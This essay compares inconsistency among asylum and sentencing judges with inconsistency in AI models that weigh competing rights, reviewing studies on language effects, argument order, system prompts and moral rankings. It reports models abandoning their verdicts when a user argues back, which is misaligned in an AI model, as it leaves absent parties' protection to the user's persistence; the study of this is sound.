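People who argue for uniformity assume that similar cases often end differently when many judges decide them. Testing this requires thousands of similar cases assigned to judges more or less at random, which the American asylum and criminal courts have. An immigration judge decides whether an applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution, which often depends on whether the judge believes the applicant. A sentencing judge chooses a punishment for someone already convicted, and has to weigh things that share no obvious measure, such as the gravity of the crime and the hardship of the person who committed it. Neither judge balances rights in the strict sense, but both have considerable discretion.

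### Asylum

In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), the law professors Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag collected decisions from every level of the US asylum system, including about 133,000 by asylum officers, the civil servants who hear many claims first, and about 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. To keep the cases comparable, they looked at decision-makers in the same office who heard applicants from the same countries. In the Miami immigration court, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Across the country, female immigration judges granted asylum at a rate 44% higher than male judges did.

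The Miami judges may have heard slightly different mixes of cases. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to allow for this in a 2016 report by estimating one representative applicant's chances before different judges. The chances still varied by 47 to 57 percentage points, depending on how the claim had reached the court.

The Miami figures also imply a rough minimum for how often one of the judges was wrong. If the two judges saw similar cases, they must have disagreed about at least 83 in every 100, because their grant rates differed by 83 percentage points. Suppose, generously, that the law allowed either answer in half of the claims. Even if the judges disagreed about all 50 of those, they must also have disagreed about at least 33 claims that had a right answer, and one of them was wrong each time. These judges were the extremes of one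 court, so the calculation is weak evidence about a typical pair, but it makes it hard to attribute all of the variation to reasonable disagreement.

### Sentencing before, under and after the guidelines

Until the 1980s an American federal judge could choose almost any sentence up to a high statutory maximum. In a 1974 study for the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge sent the same 20 case files to 50 judges to compare their sentences. In an extortion case the sentences ranged from three years with no fine to twenty years and a fine of $65,000. In 16 of the 20 cases the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison.

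Results like these helped persuade Congress to set up a commission to write sentencing guidelines, which took effect in 1987. A judge used a grid to find the range of months for the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal record, and could depart from that range only for limited reasons. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith (1999) compared judges in the same courthouses before and after the change. The average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87, and by about 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93. The guidelines reduced the gap but left most of it in place. The percentage fell faster than the number of months because sentences had become longer overall.

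In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. Crystal Yang, a law professor at Harvard, linked almost 400,000 defendants to their judges and concluded in 2014 that differences between judges had doubled since *Booker*. Yang also found that prosecutors contributed to the differences, because they seemed more willing to bring charges with mandatory minimum sentences before some judges than others. A rule that binds only judges can still leave a lot of discretion to the people who decide what comes before them, such as prosecutors.

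The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research centre at Syracuse University, compared the sentences given by individual federal judges, using records up to December 2020. Its report, *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, found that in half of US federal courthouses, the judges' median sentences differed by 16 months or more and their average sentences by 21 months or more. In 7 of the 159 courthouses compared, the judges' medians were identical, and in another 30 they were within six months of each other. TRAC acknowledges that special circumstances may explain some of the gaps, such as a judge handling an unusual share of one kind of crime.

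### Level, pattern and occasion

In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the lawyer Cass Sunstein call this *noise*, meaning unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. They distinguish several forms of it. *Level noise* is the difference between judges' averages, as when one judge is generally harsher than another. *Pattern noise* is the difference in how judges react to particular cases after accounting for their general severity. One judge may be hard on drug dealers and easy on fraudsters, while a colleague is the reverse. *Occasion noise* is the difference between how a judge decides a case today and how the same judge would have decided it last week. For example, Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue found in 2016 that US asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse an applicant if they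 had granted asylum to the previous one.

Comparisons of averages, such as TRAC's, pick up level noise and miss most of the rest. Suppose two judges hear equal numbers of drug and fraud cases:

| | Drug case | Fraud case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 6 years | 2 years | 4 years |
| Judge B | 2 years | 6 years | 4 years |

Judges' average sentences can agree perfectly even when every defendant's sentence depends heavily on which judge hears the case. This could in principle be true of the seven courthouses where TRAC found perfect agreement.

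To measure pattern noise, the same judges have to decide the same cases. A 1981 study did this with 208 federal judges and 16 invented cases, and Kahneman and his co-authors use it to separate the components. The average sentence was 7.0 years. Level noise had a standard deviation of 2.4 years, and so did pattern noise. Such components add up as squares:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² = 2.4² + 2.4² ≈ 11.5

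The total is therefore about 3.4 years, so two judges picked at random would differ by 3.8 years on average over the same defendant. Because each judge saw each case only once, the figure for pattern noise includes any occasion noise.

Some differences between judges are related to the party of the president who appointed them. Cohen and Yang (2017), in *Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions*, studied about half a million federal sentences from 1999 to 2015, in courts that assign cases to judges at random. Compared with Democratic appointees, Republican appointees gave black defendants longer sentences relative to similar white defendants, and women shorter sentences relative to similar men. The difference between the two groups in their treatment of black defendants was about half the size of the whole racial gap in sentences. If the two groups were equally severe overall, comparing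 their average sentences could miss these differences, but a black defendant's sentence would still depend partly on which party's president had appointed the judge.

A single weighting removes level noise, since only one decision-maker is left to be harsh or lenient. It also removes occasion noise if the model gives the same answer each time. But it doesn't remove the quirks behind pattern noise. If the model is hard on drug dealers and easy on fraudsters, that quirk now applies to everybody's case, whereas opposite quirks among many judges partly cancel in the average.

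### When removing noise helps

*Bias*, in the sense Kahneman and his co-authors use, is the average distance of judgments from the right answer. They combine it with noise in an equation that statisticians have used for two centuries:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The mean squared error is the average squared distance between each judgment and the right answer. Suppose the right sentence for some offence is 4 years. The judges average 4.5 years, a bias of 0.5, and their sentences vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1, which is their noise. Their mean squared error is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25. A model that always imposes 5.2 years has no noise but a bias of 1.2, so its mean squared error is 1.2² = 1.44, which is worse than the judges' even though it treats everyone alike.

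The model can be more than twice as biased as the judges and still outperform them, as long as its bias stays below the square root of 1.25, or about 1.12. This is a point in favour of uniformity, because a mediocre but consistent rule may do better than very noisy judges.

How strong the point is depends on the squaring, which counts one mistake of two years as heavily as four mistakes of one year. If mistakes count simply by their size, and the judges' sentences follow a bell curve, the comparison changes:

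| | Mean squared error | Average size of mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Judges (bias 0.5, noise 1) | 1.25 | about 0.90 |
| Model with bias 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Model with bias 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model with bias 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.20 |

The model with a bias of 1.0 does better than the judges when errors are squared, but worse when they are measured by absolute size. Squaring is reasonable if a very wrong sentence does much more damage than a slightly wrong one, and perhaps it does. But deciding whether it does requires a judgment about how much different harms matter.

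A less familiar consequence of the equation is that making decisions uniform does not by itself make them more accurate. Suppose Congress picked one of these judges by lot to decide every case, and that judge always decided in the same way. Sentences would no longer vary, but the judge might be unusually harsh or lenient, and nobody would know in advance. Averaged over the possible draws, the squared error would still be 1.25, because all of the noise would have turned into bias. Likewise, in the earlier example about precedent, repeating a court's first answer left the average number of correct decisions unchanged. A uniform model is more accurate only if its weighting is closer to the right answer than a typical judge's, and someone has to show that separately.

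Most conflicts between rights end in a yes or a no, not a number of years, but the equation still works. A decision to protect privacy can be scored as 1 and a decision to disclose as 0. If protection is right and 70% of judges would grant it, their average is 0.7, so the bias is 0.3 and its square is 0.09. The squared noise is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The sum is 0.30, which equals the share of judges who get the case wrong. A noiseless model would decide every such case the same way, so it would get all of them right or all of them wrong.

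All of this assumes that there is a right answer. Kahneman and his co-authors illustrate noise with a shooting target seen from behind, where the spread of the holes is visible but the bullseye is not. Researchers can likewise measure how far judges disagree about the plumber's old conviction without knowing whether the chatbot should reveal it, but they cannot measure bias without knowing the right answer. If the question is indeterminate, the difficulty is worse, because the target has no bullseye. A developer who reported that a model had low bias on such questions would be reporting its distance from a standard the developer had chosen, such as the raters' average opinion.

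In the middle band, the equation gives no reason to remove noise, since there is no error for noise to add to. The plumber's complaint about unequal treatment remains, but it concerns fairness rather than accuracy. Even calling the variation "unwanted", as the definition of noise does, requires an argument there. People want two doctors to read an X-ray alike, but it is less obvious that they want every judge to strike the same balance between privacy and a free press.

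In practice, the range of defensible decisions is limited. Perhaps any sentence from three to six years would have been defensible in the 1974 extortion case. But three years and twenty years can hardly both be defensible, so at least one of those judges made a mistake, even if nobody can say what the ideal sentence was.

### A war-crimes appeal and a car accident

The sentencing studies show that judges differ, but not why. Two laboratory experiments varied the law and the parties separately to see which influenced real judges. The law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago later gave the same tasks to language models.

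Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal. The case was real, with small changes, and the briefs focused on one easily understood point of law. Some judges received a precedent that favoured the defendant and others one against him, though neither precedent was strong. Separately, some read about a sympathetic defendant and others about an unsympathetic one, a difference that had no bearing on the point of law. In a survey, law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

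They were wrong. The precedent had no detectable effect, but judges upheld one defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other's. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal considerations and policy, but not what kind of man the defendant was.

With only 31 judges, a gap of 45 points amounts to about seven of them deciding differently, and the margin of error is roughly 30 points or more in either direction. The precedent could also have had a fair-sized effect that the experiment was too small to detect. But a later experiment with 299 judges from seven countries, using a similar appeal, also found a barely detectable effect of precedent, and estimated it to be smaller than the effect of the defendant's irrelevant attributes.

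The 45-point gap reflects the judges' shared leaning towards the man they found sympathetic, rather than differences in leniency between judges, so it isn't noise in Kahneman's sense. If the man's character really was irrelevant, this leaning is a bias, and reassigning cases among the judges would not remove it. A model would avoid the bias only if it didn't have the same leaning.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o and got nearly the opposite result. The model responded strongly to the precedent and not at all to the defendant's character, as law students had in the same experiment. The researchers then tried to make it behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*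 (2025), an account of these attempts that Anthropic's Claude drafted and the two researchers lightly edited, describes the tendency as deeply embedded in the model's architecture. The failed prompts are weak evidence for that claim. They show that GPT-4o's formalism, its habit of following the legal materials and little else, persisted despite the instructions the researchers tried, but different training might have changed it.

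In the other experiment, *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. The choice mattered because only one state's law capped damages. They varied the court's location (Wyoming or South Dakota), the locations of the accident and the parties' shared home (Kansas or Nebraska), and the sympathetic party (plaintiff or defendant).

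The two courts were included to compare a rule with a standard. Wyoming follows the old rule, *lex loci delicti*, that the law of the place of the accident governs. South Dakota asks which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Suppose the accident happened in the state with the cap, and both parties live in the state without one. The cap applies under Wyoming's rule, but a judge using South Dakota's standard has to weigh the place of the accident against the parties' shared home. In a dispute about compensation, the judge will often apply the home state's law, which lets the victim recover in full.

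Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard did. In a 2021 draft they had described the evidence on rules and standards as stronger, so their finding on that comparison is shaky. This time sympathy had no effect. Many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require the cap. Spamann and Klerman (2023), describing the experiment to other lawyers, add that judges leaned somewhat towards the plaintiff under both the rule and the standard, and that those who should have applied the modern standard tended to reach the result the old rule would have produced.

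Posner and Saran repeated the task with OpenAI's GPT-5, and Posner described the result in a public lecture in April 2026. According to the University of Chicago Law School's report on the lecture, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the model applied the governing law with complete consistency and without a mistake, whereas the judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

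| | War-crimes appeal | Car accident |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the law on the judges | None detectable | Weak at best |
| Effect of sympathy on the judges | 45 percentage points | None found |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| What the model did | Followed precedent, ignored sympathy | Followed the law every time |

The comparison between the judges and the model is uneven because 61 judges each decided once, while one model, GPT-5, decided many times. A single judge who took the car-accident case repeatedly might also have looked fairly consistent. The experiments show that 61 judges vary more than one GPT-5 does, which is relevant to replacing many judges with one model, but they don't show how much of the judges' variation comes from inconsistency within each judge.

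### Error or judgment?

Posner and Saran follow Klerman and Spamann in counting a departure from the law as an error. But they point out that such departures may not be lawless, because a standard gives judges some discretion, and a judge who uses it may reach a result that a superficial reading of the doctrine would not suggest. The number of "errors" under South Dakota's standard is therefore better read as an upper limit on the number of real mistakes.

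Posner and Saran go further and suggest that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength. They write that human judges can depart from rules that "would produce bad outcomes from a moral, social, or policy standpoint" (quoted in Norton and Rapoport 2025, *Cyber-U*). In support, they argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the human judges, because it decided much as the students did and few people think that students are better judges than judges are.

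This argument is weaker than it sounds. Judges may be better than students overall and still be worse at one thing, such as ignoring whether they like a defendant. If medical students washed their hands more often than experienced doctors, that would not count against hand-washing. The comparison shows that GPT-4o lacks something that sets judges apart from students, but the two sides disagree about whether that something is wisdom or a bad habit.

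If the judges in the war-crimes experiment were using their discretion properly, it is odd that none of them mentioned it. A judge who thinks that a defendant's character should affect the outcome can write that down, and a higher court can then accept or reject the reason. Posner attributes the silence to what he calls the "paradox of the official story", in which judges publicly justify their decisions in formal terms whatever actually moved them. That may well be true, and it defends the judges' wisdom, but it also implies that their decisions are arbitrary, because a higher court cannot review an unstated reason and the losing party cannot answer it. The models are no better in this respect since, as Posner also says, the reasons they print may not be what drove their decisions.

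The car-accident case only partly fits the flattering reading. Judges who awarded full compensation despite a cap may have thought the cap unjust, which would be an intelligible moral reason and would fit with the lean towards plaintiffs under both approaches. But Wyoming's rule gave them no discretion to act on that reason, and the judges who did have discretion, under South Dakota's standard, tended to fall back on the older, more mechanical rule. Judges who were departing from the law to do justice would be unlikely to ignore discretion when they had it and depart from a rule that allowed none. Some probably just misapplied an unfamiliar test in the 50 minutes available.

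Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge who co-wrote *Cyber-U*, describes a more open way to deal with a bad rule. When binding law requires a result that seems wrong, Norton's approach is to "hold my nose and do it", perhaps adding a footnote that urges the higher court to reconsider. This keeps the decision predictable and records the objection. It is one judge's account of good practice, and the experiments suggest that actual practice varies.

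Departures from a clear rule look mostly like error, or at least like the use of a power that the rule did not give. Differences under a standard are partly error and partly the discretion that the standard was meant to allow, and the experiments cannot separate the two. Sympathy for a defendant is harder to classify, because it would be a proper consideration in choosing a sentence but not in deciding a point of law, which was the judges' task.

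Balancing resembles South Dakota's standard much more than Wyoming's rule. GPT-5 could score perfectly because the researchers could say in advance which state's law applied. Nobody can do that for the plumber if his case is in the middle band, and a formalist model has no precedent to follow unless someone supplies one. Posner accepts that some cases could go either way, and said of them in the lecture, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." He wants someone who can be held accountable for the result, and doesn't suppose that a human would be more accurate.

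## Whether one AI model applies one weighting

The arguments for and against uniform AI both depend on a deployed model weighing competing rights the same way every time. GPT-5 was that consistent in the car-accident experiment, which had a known right answer, but models are much less consistent on questions that require balancing.

### When an answer should change

Suppose a customer asks about the plumber's old conviction, and the chatbot refuses to answer. Other customers then ask about him too.

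| What is different | What the chatbot does | Kind of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Refuses in other words | Harmless |
| The plumber will keep this customer's house keys for a month | Answers | Sensitivity to relevant context |
| The customer writes in Spanish, not English | Answers | Sensitivity to irrelevant wording |

The customer who hands over her keys has a stronger interest in knowing, so a chatbot that answers her may be applying the same weighting as before. But the choice of language doesn't change anyone's interests, so a chatbot that protects the plumber in English and exposes him in Spanish is treating like cases differently.

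Random variation in the result can also do harm, even if it favours no group of customers. If the chatbot refuses nine times in ten, and each new conversation is an independent try, a customer who asks seven times has a 52% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.9⁷). One answer is enough to expose the plumber, so an inconsistent chatbot protects him less than one would expect from its average refusal rate.

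### Repeating the question and changing the facts

The simplest test is to ask a model the same question more than once. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) drew 500 hard questions from real disputes, each with the facts, the competing arguments and a question about who should win. They set the models' temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, to zero. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 still sometimes named different winners when asked the same question again.

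Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 15 similar cases that had split appellate judges. Given the facts without any arguments, these three models chose the side they usually favored in each case in 89% to 97% of runs. At 89%, two people who asked the same question would get opposite answers between 11% and 20% of the time. The rate would be 11% if all the inconsistency came from a few cases in which the model chose each side half the time, and 20% if every case were equally inconsistent.

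Cases that divide appellate judges probably lie in or near the middle band, where neither answer is necessarily a mistake but the complaint about unequal treatment is strongest.

Rewording can add to the variation. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports that models give unstable answers to questions about the ordinary meaning of legal terms and describes an earlier experiment by Choi that used Claude 3.5 to paraphrase the scenarios.

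Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, changed the facts instead of the wording. They produced 177,100 versions of 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, altering details that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's sex, the level of the court or whether the trial was broadcast. At temperature zero, such a change altered the model's output in about 18% of documents, averaged over 15 models. Some of that may be random variation between runs on the same text, but 14 of the 15 models showed more statistically significant biases than chance would produce. When sex or household registration made a difference, women generally received shorter sentences and people registered in rural areas tended to receive longer ones.

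The researchers had to decide which facts were irrelevant. A defendant's occupation usually should not affect the sentence, but it can matter legally when the crime is accepting bribes, so they left such cases out of that test. They could rely on Chinese law to settle this, but a developer testing a chatbot on the plumber has no such authority and must choose a weighting before deciding which differences the chatbot should ignore.

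### Limits on rights in eight languages

The most direct evidence on rights comes from *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026). Samway, Takagi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right to protect some other interest. The scenarios covered 24 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, two levels of severity and three settings (normal times, civil unrest and natural disaster). In one mild scenario, young people must do three months of paid community service. In a severe one, security forces detain people without charge on the basis of secret intelligence. The team then used Google Translate to translate the English texts into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Romanian, Russian, Spanish and Zulu, which brought the total to 1,152 scenarios.

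Eleven models then rated how acceptable the government's action was, from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). They accepted limits on rights most readily in Chinese and Hindi. GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings varied most across languages, from 2.82 in Spanish to 4.6 in Hindi. In Zulu, ratings ranged from 1.74 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.30 for Qwen 2.5.

To check that the pattern did not depend on the Universal Declaration, the researchers repeated the test with scenarios based on the European Convention on Human Rights. These are some of the average scores:

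| Model | English | Romanian | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.07 | 2.20 | 2.24 | 2.55 |
| GPT-4o | 2.82 | 2.87 | 3.07 | 3.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.45 | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.55 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 3.04 | 3.50 | 3.51 | 3.85 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.85 | 3.35 | 3.49 | 4.32 |
| Average of all eleven | 2.85 | 3.00 | 3.07 | 3.39 |

All eleven models scored higher in Chinese than in English, by about half a point on average. This is equivalent to a model moving one point towards the government in half the scenarios.

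Bad translation may account for part of the gap. In one scenario, a hurricane leaves much of the country without power, meaning electricity, but the Chinese version uses *quanli*, which means power in the sense of authority. Samway and colleagues checked the translations by translating them back into English, which could miss this mistake because *quanli* comes back as "power".

Even if different countries may legitimately strike different balances, this is a poor defence of the gap here, because language is only a crude guide to where a user lives. The scenarios name no country, and people who write in Chinese or Spanish live under many different legal systems. A chatbot needs to know the user's location to follow local law.

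The format of the answer also affected the scores. The models either gave a number or wrote a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 then scored. On 20 English scenarios that four graduate students also rated, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.24 above the students' average when it gave a number and 0.85 above it when it wrote a paragraph. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.14 above the average with a number and 0.60 below it with a paragraph. Writing a paragraph lets a model consider both sides, so some of the change might be an improvement. Some might also come from the scoring, since two people who checked a sample of paragraphs gave the same score only 56% of the time, although they were within a point of each other 95% of the time.

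The four students disagreed widely. Their averages ran from 2.10 to 3.60, and one chose "strongly endorse" for eight of the 20 scenarios while another never chose it. The gap between the highest and lowest averages is nearly three times the typical model's shift from English to Chinese. Four students are a tiny sample, but their answers suggest that an inconsistent model may still vary less than a group of people.

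Other shifts look like a proper response to context. All the models accepted mild restrictions more readily than severe ones. They accepted severe restrictions least in normal times, more during civil unrest and most after a natural disaster. Human rights treaties let governments suspend some rights in a grave emergency, so a model that ignored emergencies would be weighing badly. The models also accepted restrictions on freedom from torture and the presumption of innocence much less readily than restrictions on property, freedom of movement or education. This ranking is contestable, but it is part of a weighting and not a sign of inconsistency.

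The largest effect came from instructions. A business that builds a product on someone else's model can give it a standing instruction, called a system prompt. Samway and colleagues told the models to be staunch defenders "above all else" of either individual rights or government authority. In English, the average score differed by 3.10 points between the two prompts, out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B averaged 2.27 without instructions and close to 5 when told to defend authority. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 under the same prompt in English, but the prompt affected it more in other languages.

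A model told to put authority above all else predictably does so, which shows that one model can apply many weightings. Two customers using different products built on the same model may get answers that differ as much as answers from rival companies. The argument from uniformity therefore applies at most to one product with one set of instructions.

### Written principles and actual choices

A developer could try to fix the weighting by training the model on a list of principles. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how much such a list leaves to whoever applies it. They used two public collections of paired chatbot answers, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University (PKU), in which human raters had marked the better answer. For each pair, the researchers asked which answer each of 21 principles favoured.

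- *Consensus*: at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other. Asked whom to call in an emergency, "911" beats "the emergency telephone number".
- *Conflict*: at least two principles favour different answers. For a headache, "take an aspirin" is more helpful, while "see a doctor" refers the user to an expert.
- *Indifference*: no principle favours either answer. For staying healthy, "eat a balanced meal" and "exercise regularly" do equally well.

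In Anthropic's collection, 51% of pairs showed consensus, 16% conflict and 33% indifference. In PKU's, the shares were 39%, 14% and 47%. So the principles did not settle which answer was better for about half of the pairs in Anthropic's collection and most of those in PKU's.

Buyl and colleagues call a choice between two answers arbitrary if it goes against a consensus among the principles. *Discretion arbitrariness* is the share of consensus pairs in which a rater with a preference picks the answer that the principles disfavour.

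| Who chose | Anthropic's data | PKU's data |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3 8B, fine-tuned | 67.3% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.65% | 0.93% |

GPT-4o looks almost perfectly principled, but the researchers had also used GPT-4o to decide which answer each principle favoured. The "consensus" was therefore GPT-4o's own reading of the principles, and its score shows only that its overall choices agree with that reading. This is some evidence that GPT-4o is consistent with itself, but not that its reading is right. The same method can make human raters look more arbitrary than they are, because a rater who understood "avoid harm" differently from GPT-4o would count as arbitrary even if they applied the principle faithfully every time.

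The researchers define *principle supremacy* as the share of clashes between two principles in which a rater sides with a given one. Suppose privacy and helpfulness favour different answers in 50 pairs, and a rater picks the more private answer in 40. Privacy's supremacy over helpfulness is then 0.8, and helpfulness's supremacy over privacy is 0.2. This is a weighting inferred from the rater's decisions. But a value of 0.8 does not show whether the rater was inconsistent, because the other ten pairs may have involved trivial intrusions on privacy and urgent needs for help.

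In Anthropic's collection, which was about avoiding harm, human raters gave the most priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and the least to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. No principle prevailed in every conflict. Many pairs of principles conflicted fewer than ten times, so the individual percentages are rough.

Training did not reliably pass the raters' priorities on to a chatbot. Developers usually train a *reward model* to predict what raters prefer, and use its scores to train the language model. On Anthropic's data, a reward model based on Llama-3 8B ordered 14% of the pairs of principles differently from the human raters. The Llama language model trained with such scores ordered 71% of them differently, against 69% before that training. However, the researchers tested the language model by asking it which of two answers was better,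 while the training had shaped what it writes. A small model that goes against the consensus more often than chance may just be bad at comparing answers. The result suggests that developers should measure a model's weighting after training and not assume that it matches the raters'.

### Skilled advocates and insistent users

Judges hear arguments before they decide, and a good argument should sometimes change the result. To test how much model judges depend on who is arguing, Suttle and Lillis had four models write arguments for both sides of their 15 cases and gave the arguments to 20 judging set-ups. They assigned these advocates to sides at random, so each would win about half the time if the judge looked only at the merits.

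None of the AI judges applied a single weighting. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in between 63% and just over 90% of cases, depending on the judge. When the judge was a large proprietary model, the range was about 66% to 79%.

Part of this is legitimate, because a strong advocate may raise a point that a weak one missed. When Suttle and Lillis set an advocate against a copy of itself that had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case, the better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though only slightly. But the judges also seem to respond to something other than legal merit. They consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither of the two law graduates who rated the arguments put it last. The graduates are an unreliable standard, since they agreed on only 100 of 180 comparisons.

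The order of the arguments should not matter. When Suttle and Lillis swapped it, the verdict changed in 11% to 18% of trials with the large proprietary models, and in 58% with the smallest GPT-5 model on its lowest reasoning setting. They conclude that in almost all cases order has a much larger effect than the models' ordinary variation between runs. This seems right for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which changed its verdict in 16% to 18% of swaps, whereas two identical runs without arguments would disagree at most about 10% of the time. It is doubtful for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which changed its verdict in 11% of swaps, because repeated runs might differ that often anyway.

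A chatbot usually hears from only one side. The customer can argue for disclosure, while the plumber doesn't know he is being discussed. In a further test, the researchers gave each model an argument against its own verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% to 18% of trials when it saw only the argument, but in 55% to 66% when the prompt also included its earlier answer, as in a normal conversation. GPT-5.1 switched in only 6% to 11% of trials when its earlier answer was included. If a chatbot gave way as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5, the plumber's protection would depend on whether the customer accepted a refusal or argued back.

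### Can the choices be ranked?

Alexy's formula assumes one can put numbers on competing interests. That is impossible if a decision-maker prefers privacy to free expression, free expression to safety, and safety to privacy, because privacy would then have to weigh more than itself. Choices that avoid such circles are *transitive*.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models for transitivity, including GPT-5.2 and a version of Grok 4.1. The models read pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and chose the worse one. Each described a violation of one of seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each model judged all 21 pairs of principles in both orders, using six sets of descriptions that ranged from grave to trivial. This gave 60 sets of choices across the five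 models.

They read the probability of each choice directly from the model and applied three tests.

| Test | What it requires | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak ranking | One ranking agrees with every choice at a probability of at least 50% | 36 of 60 |
| Firm ranking | The same at a probability of at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture of rankings | The model could be drawing a complete ranking at random each time | 13 of 60 |

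The mixture test allows for a model that represents several moral outlooks, but it rules out some patterns of choices. If a model always put privacy above free expression and free expression above safety, every ranking in the mixture would put privacy above safety. The model would then fail the test if it chose privacy over safety only half the time.

Wasson and colleagues describe the structure in these results as weak and unstable. The 36 passes are stronger evidence of structure than that suggests, since 21 coin tosses would produce a complete ranking only about once in 416 attempts. The models seem to have priorities, but these are rarely firm. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest, with a weak ranking in 10 of its 12 sets and a firm one in 6.

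A model's ranking of wrongs may reasonably change with how grave they are, since a serious breach of loyalty can be worse than a slight physical injury. It is not reasonable for the ranking to change with the order of presentation. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed either the ranking or which choices were inconsistent with it. In one set, physical harm came first in Grok's ranking with one order and second to last with the other.

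When the researchers averaged each model's choices over all the sets, the choices seemed more consistent. Four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set. A developer who published only averages could therefore report a stable moral outlook that no user encountered in any one conversation.

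The models had to answer immediately, without the step-by-step reasoning that many products use, so the experiment does not show whether reasoning would make their choices more orderly.

### One tilt and unequal treatment

These findings suggest that a model can lean the same way for all its users on average and still treat similar users differently, which is worse than either side of the argument usually imagines. In the European Convention test, Claude Sonnet 4 leaned against the government in all four languages and Mistral Large 2 leaned towards it in all four, yet both shifted by about half a point or more between English and Chinese.

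Inconsistency in a model's decisions adds to its squared error. In the earlier sentencing example, a perfectly consistent model with a bias of one year had a mean squared error of 1.00, lower than the judges' 1.25. If irrelevant wording also makes the model's sentences vary, with a standard deviation of 0.6 years, its error rises to 1² + 0.6² = 1.36, which is higher than the judges'. The model has the lower error only if that standard deviation is below half a year.

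Judges with opposite leanings partly offset one another across a country. A model that leans one way overall but is inconsistent from case to case provides neither this offsetting nor equal treatment. Where courts assign cases at random, which judge a person gets is largely luck. A chatbot's answer may instead depend on the user's language, persistence or skill at arguing, so people who are already at a disadvantage could lose more often.

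It is unclear how common this combination is. None of these experiments compares a deployed chatbot with a court on the same conflicts between rights. Courts are not very consistent either, as the asylum judges in Miami showed, so a model that changes its answer in 18% of cases could still be more consistent than a court.

### Measuring and reducing the inconsistency

Defenders of AI can fairly reply that a model's inconsistency is much easier to detect than a court's. Samway and colleagues spent about $1,000 on their experiments, and Suttle and Lillis ran 24,000 trials. A researcher can give a model the same case a thousand times, change one word and compare the results, but a judge would remember the case and wouldn't have time for so many repetitions.

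Some kinds of inconsistency also have simple remedies. A developer can present the arguments in both orders and send the case to a person if the verdict changes, or have the model translate every question into one language before weighing it. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes training a model to give the same information however a user phrases the question, with warranty terms and company policies as examples. Training can aim at a known right answer in those examples, but the plumber's case may not have one.

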